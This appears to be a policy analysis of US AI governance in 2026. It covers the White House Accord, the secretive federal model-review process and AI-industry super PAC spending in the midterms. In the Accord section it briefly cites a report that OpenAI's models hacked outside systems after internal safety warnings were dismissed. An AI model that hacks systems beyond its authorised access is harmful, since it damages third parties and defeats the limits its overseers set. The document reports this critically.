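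But companies could not easily tell what the government expected of them. The Information reported in November, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), that officials would not publish details of the review system. SB 53 at least specifies what a developer must publish and how many days it has to report an incident. The Senate draft would have given companies an express right to challenge a blocked release in court. Secrecy also makes it hard to know whether the government treats competitors equally. This matters especially for Anthropic, because its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had become a favourite target of Trump's supporters. There is no proof that politics influenced the June decision, but the government cannot easily show that it didn't without published criteria.

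### The White House Accord

On 29 September, the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia came to the White House and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Two weeks earlier, Johnson had said that he and Trump were "summoning" the industry's leaders. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards.

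Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but it is much weaker than one because it sets no penalty for a company that breaks its promises. It also mentions future "laws or regulations", so the government could still impose stricter rules. Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership, while Amodei called the Accord only "a start".

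Events that day showed the weakness of self-policing. The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is accurate, OpenAI had staff who noticed the danger but nobody with the authority to make executives listen. An independent board could help if it had the power to delay a release. Anthropic's draft investor prospectus, leaked that week, warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Trump had called such risks a hoax two weeks earlier.

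The White House made the promises more specific on 3 December. Reuters reported, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The six are the same as the Accord's signatories, except that Elon Musk's SpaceX is listed instead of his AI company, xAI. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

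The companies have promised to hire auditors before anyone has set the standards. They have also accepted, in principle, the outside audits that industry opponents helped remove from SB 53 in 2025. An audit under the Obernolte–Trahan bill would have been more reliable, because the government would license the auditors and receive their reports, and a company that refused an audit could face a lawsuit.

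The Accord may still have some legal effect. State attorneys general were already suing OpenAI for allegedly misleading the public about safety. If a company advertises its commitment to the Accord and then ignores its auditors, an attorney general could cite that promise as evidence of deception. Florida or California might therefore find it easier to enforce the voluntary agreement signed at the White House than the federal government would.

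### Regulation by discretion

Trump's AI policy in 2026 was deregulatory in the sense that it created no binding duties for every frontier developer. Federal statutes contained no AI safety rules, and he opposed new safety laws, asked Congress to override state ones and relied on companies to police themselves.

In practice, the government had more control over frontier models than it had a year earlier. It could ask to see them before release, persuade a company to limit a launch and, in at least one case, force a withdrawal. Officials decided case by case instead of applying a published rule. This approach has one clear advantage over the state laws, because neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives regulators a general power to stop the release of a dangerous model. Its main weakness is that it depends on the judgement of the president and his advisers. They may act too late, favour one company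 or lose interest, and the next president could abandon the arrangement.

This was a mixed result for the coalition. The investors avoided a federal safety law, and smaller companies were mostly unaffected. But the largest developers did not get the single, predictable national rule the coalition had promised them. The federal government could now interrupt their business at short notice, and they still had to obey the laws of California and, from January 2027, New York.

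Populists disagreed over how far the president's discretion could replace a law. Steve Bannon still preferred presidential action in September. The withdrawal of Anthropic's models came close to how he wanted Trump to use his power, but the June order and the Accord left out the compulsory approval he had asked for in May. Hawley was glad that the administration was testing some models informally, but he told reporters two weeks before the Accord that he would "like to put a little more process around it" so that people could be sure the testing would continue.

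## Campaign money and the 2026 elections

In August 2025, a month after the Senate removed the moratorium, investors and technology executives founded Leading the Future to help elect a friendlier Congress. Supporters of AI safety rules formed their own committees in response, largely with Anthropic's help. By the election of 3 November 2026, super PACs with AI money had spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Democrats won both chambers, but there is little sign that AI money decided the result.

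### Leading the Future

Moore (2025) reported in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* that the founders started with $100 million and wanted to defeat candidates who favoured stricter regulation. The founders copied Fairshake, a network of cryptocurrency super PACs that spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections. Fairshake supported friendly candidates in both parties, and Congress later passed a law the cryptocurrency industry wanted.

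Josh Vlasto, who helps run Leading the Future, describes its aim more mildly. He told CNBC that the group wanted a "broad, national, consistent framework" and was not against state laws, and pointed out that it supported the final version of the RAISE Act (CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026)).

The group passes most of its money to two other super PACs, Think Big for Democratic candidates and American Mission for Republicans. In October 2026 a third, Building the Future, began advertising for candidates who support data centres. An affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, campaigns on issues and does not have to name its donors.

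In April 2026 Leading the Future said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, which tracks Federal Election Commission filings, puts the super PACs' total at $80.8 million. The difference may be pledges or money that went to the non-profit.

Four people gave $75 million of the total in the filings. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave $25 million together. Brockman later told OpenAI's staff that he had no plans to give a second $25 million, calling the matter "so much of a distraction" (Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

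The network spent $37.6 million on 50 congressional races: $18.8 million to support Republicans, $10.6 million to support Democrats and $8.2 million to oppose Democrats. It spent nearly all of that $8.2 million against Alex Bores. It reported no spending against any Republican.

### Advertisements about other subjects

Few of the advertisements were about AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future's money paid for one advertisement that praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, because he "fought back against MAGA", and another that called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior".

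Its opponents did the same. Public First's committees backed a Democrat and a Republican in Texas with advertisements that presented opposite views of Trump and did not mention AI.

Matt Sledge, a reporter who follows this spending, told The Intercept (2026) that voters dislike the AI industry, so its super PACs run advertisements about other issues and expect the winners to remember who helped them. This tactic makes election results a poor guide to what voters think of AI policy, and a member of Congress who wins this way has no mandate to override state laws.

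### Meta and Public First

Meta concentrated on the states, where legislators were writing most of the AI rules. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that Meta's super PACs planned to spend $65 million on state candidates, including in California, Illinois and Texas. Meta and Google also created California Leads, a $10 million super PAC for races in the California legislature. By August, more than $20 million of AI industry money had gone into state races, mostly from these two companies.

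On the other side, two former members of Congress announced Public First in November 2025. Brad Carson, a Democrat who also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, leads Jobs and Democracy, its super PAC for Democratic candidates. Chris Stewart, a Republican from Utah, leads Defending Our Values, its super PAC for Republicans. Their non-profit, Public First Action, said in June 2026 that it had raised $80 million.

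Anthropic has given Public First Action $40 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the company barred the non-profit from spending this money on elections. The condition has limited practical effect, because the group can spend Anthropic's money on public education and save its other donations for campaigns. According to the filings Koltai examined, Public First Action passed about $24 million to its super PACs, and it does not have to disclose who donated that money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to the network's campaign spending.

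Some critics suspect that Anthropic wants rules that would help its own business (Citation Needed's *Networks*). Anthropic would have to obey them too, but it already does much of what they require, so complying might cost its competitors more.

A smaller group, Guardrails Alliance, appeared in June 2026. Two Democratic operatives founded it to oppose Leading the Future. Its donors include current and former OpenAI employees and John O'Farrell, a former partner at Andreessen's firm.

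### Alex Bores's primary in New York

Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, ran for the Manhattan congressional seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. The district is safely Democratic, so the primary on 23 June would in effect decide the election.

Leading the Future supported the RAISE Act as signed but opposed Bores, largely because he had pushed for the stricter version, CNBC reported. Its advertisements attacked him over his earlier job at Palantir, a data company that worked for the immigration agency ICE. Bores said he had left Palantir over that work. Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir, donated to Leading the Future.

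AI-focused super PACs spent nearly $19 million to support Bores, including about $13 million from Jobs and Democracy, according to Jenkins. That was more than twice the $8.2 million that Leading the Future spent against him. Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, gave $10 million to support another candidate, Micah Lasher.

Lasher won with 39% of the vote. Bores came a close second and Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, a distant third. In his victory speech, Lasher told the two AI companies, "I won’t be taking my cues from either of you" on protecting children, jobs and the environment (Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*).

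The candidate Leading the Future spent money against lost, but the group gained little on policy. Lasher, who won, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on building data centres, so he is also likely to oppose the coalition on AI regulation in Congress.

It is also unclear whether the attacks hurt Bores. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that supports safety laws, said that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). The attacks made him nationally known, but $19 million of supportive advertising could have produced the same rise, and a single race is not enough to separate the two effects. His defeat also does not show that voters rejected AI rules, since they chose a candidate with similar views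 whom observers had expected to win.

The campaign may have mattered more as a warning. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. A state legislator who saw $8 million go into one primary might hesitate to sponsor a strict bill. But Bores's supporters showed that a sponsor of AI rules could attract even more money.

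### Republicans and the AI committees

No Republican supporter of AI rules faced a campaign from Leading the Future like the one against Bores. Doug Fiefia, the author of Utah's failed frontier AI bill, denounced AI super PACs during his state Senate primary, which he won, but there is no record of one spending against him.

Marsha Blackburn ran for governor of Tennessee on a related issue, promising to stop pupils using phones in school "from bell to bell". Semafor's *The year tech started losing* notes that she shared this idea with Kathy Hochul, the Democrat who signed the RAISE Act. Protecting children from technology was evidently a safer theme than frontier models for a Republican in a state that Trump had won easily. As governor, Blackburn would leave the Senate's talks on preemption but could sign or veto Tennessee's own AI laws.

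Both sides supported Byron Donalds, the Republican front-runner, in Florida's race for governor. Leading the Future pledged $5 million for him, and Jenkins reported that Public First ran advertisements praising his apparent opposition to federal preemption. Donalds had also signalled support for Ron DeSantis's AI Bill of Rights. At least one group must have misjudged him or wanted a likely governor's goodwill regardless of his views.

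Leading the Future spent its largest sum on a Republican in South Carolina, putting $5.2 million into supporting Darline Graham for the Senate. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. The coalition's money made the nickname easier to believe, though it did not create the anger about data centres.

Super PACs that favour AI safety rules spent money against at least two Republicans, Laurie Buckhout of North Carolina and Gabe Evans of Colorado. Evans had asked the Commerce Department to put the RAISE Act on its list of burdensome state laws. The Public First network spent $600,000 against him, and he lost to the Democrat Manny Rutinel. You Can Push Back, a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, had spent $977,000 to help Rutinel in his primary (White, 2026, *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*).

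| Race | Money from AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Nearly $19 million for Alex Bores; $8.2 million against | Bores lost |
| Illinois's 2nd District, Democratic primary | $1.4 million for Jesse Jackson Jr.; about $1 million on the other side | Jackson lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $5.2 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| North Carolina's 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary; $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
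| Colorado's 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans; $977,000 for Manny Rutinel in his primary | Evans lost |

Jackson, who ran in Illinois, was a former congressman who had pleaded guilty in a fraud case in 2013. Fortune (2026) reported that Jobs and Democracy spent about $1 million against him. Buckhout's opponent in the general election was Don Davis, a sitting Democratic congressman. The spending against her came from Guardrails Alliance.

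### Why the success rates mislead

The committees' overall records look much better than their results in the table. By early July, according to CNBC's figures, Leading the Future had supported 26 candidates in completed primaries, and 25 of them (96%) had won. Public First had supported the winner in 10 of 11 races (91%).

Such win rates are weak evidence of influence because the committees choose whom to support. If each of those 26 candidates had already had a 95% chance of winning, about 25 would have won without any help. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calls supporting such candidates a "back the winners" strategy. It raised the overall win rate of Fairshake, the crypto network, which won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

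Crypto and AI groups together achieved their aims in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats, or 91%, but only 72% of their primary money went to the winning side (White, in *Election results*). They spent more heavily in the races they were less sure of winning.

Leading the Future pledged $1.5 million for three candidates in reliably Republican districts in Georgia, Montana and Iowa. All three had primary challengers, so the money could still affect who won the seats. But Trump had already endorsed two of them, according to Fox News, and his endorsement probably helped them more than advertising could.

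The AI committees mostly avoided close races in the autumn. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The campaign finance experts he interviewed thought the industry had realised how unpopular it was. According to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), Leading the Future had $31.5 million at the end of June. It finished with just over $20 million.

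The losses in November are also weak evidence about the money's effect, whether Public First's in Evans's race or Leading the Future's in Graham's. The country voted about four points more Democratic than the public polls had suggested (Yglesias 2026, *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*), and many Republicans would have lost with or without an AI committee behind them.

The money could still matter after the election. Members in safe seats tend to stay in Congress for years, and some will be grateful to the donors who supported them. Fairshake's donors got a favourable law after the 2024 elections, although Trump and many Republicans already supported the crypto industry.

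### What Democrats can do with Congress

Democrats will hold both chambers of Congress from January 2027. Smith (2026) acknowledges in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the main issue of the campaign. But opposition to data centres helped Democrats in some important races, according to Chow (2026) in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*. On election day, voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, Stan reported. Politicians therefore received a much clearer message from voters about data centres than about frontier models.

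The new majority will decide which bills reach a vote. Mike Johnson and Steve Scalise will no longer control the House schedule, and Maria Cantwell is in line to replace Ted Cruz as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee. Scalise told CNBC in July that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do", but from January he will need Democratic leaders to agree.

Many Democrats would accept a national standard but disagree with the coalition about whether it should be a floor or a ceiling. A floor sets minimum duties and lets states add to them, so California could still require independent audits if Congress did not. A ceiling stops states from requiring more. Ted Lieu, who co-chairs the House Democrats' commission on AI, told CNBC that members of both parties disapproved of "preempting with nothing". He also noted that many Democrats had supported a children's online safety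 bill that treats its federal privacy standard as a floor.

A federal floor protects the states' role but gives companies little of the uniformity they want. The Obernolte–Trahan bill offered one possible compromise, in which strict federal duties on developers would replace state laws for three years. Carson's group rejected that bill, but he told CNBC that preemption would be natural if Congress adopted a truly comprehensive federal approach.

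Trump can veto any bill Congress passes, and Democrats are far short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity* (Londono, 2026), an article for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the threat of a veto could push Congress towards light rules that deal with the main concerns. This is plausible for audits, since Trump has already called the companies' promises in the White House Accord "morally binding" and would have to explain why they should not be legally binding. A power to block dangerous models is much less likely, because he has said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong president.

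Democrats could also attach AI rules to a bill Trump needs, as Scalise tried to do with preemption in the defence bill. A spending bill could forbid the Justice Department from using its budget to sue states over AI laws, much as Ed Markey proposed in December 2025. Trump would have to accept the condition or risk a government shutdown. But Senate Republicans could filibuster such a bill, and Democrats would share the blame for a shutdown.

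The majority's committee chairs do not need the president's signature to summon executives or subpoena documents, including the government's frontier-model testing rules, which the administration has refused to publish. The administration may resist these demands in court, but AI companies would find it harder to refuse them.

Josh Hawley and the other Republican populists will have less control over the agenda, because Hawley will lose the subcommittee he used to question AI companies. But his vote may become more valuable. Democrats will want Republican support to end filibusters, and his bill with Richard Blumenthal would let them create federal testing without giving up any state law. The bill would also give Hawley a larger role than he had under Republican leaders, who never brought it to a vote.

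He would need many more allies to override a veto. Only about six Republican senators opposed the moratorium before the compromise collapsed in 2025. One of them, Susan Collins, lost her seat in November, and another, Rand Paul, blocked a kill-switch bill in September. In July, Public First announced $15 million to support a dozen Republican members of Congress it considered friendly to AI rules. But most Republicans supported by either AI network in the closest races lost. The Democratic victory removed some of the Republicans a bipartisan safety law would have needed.
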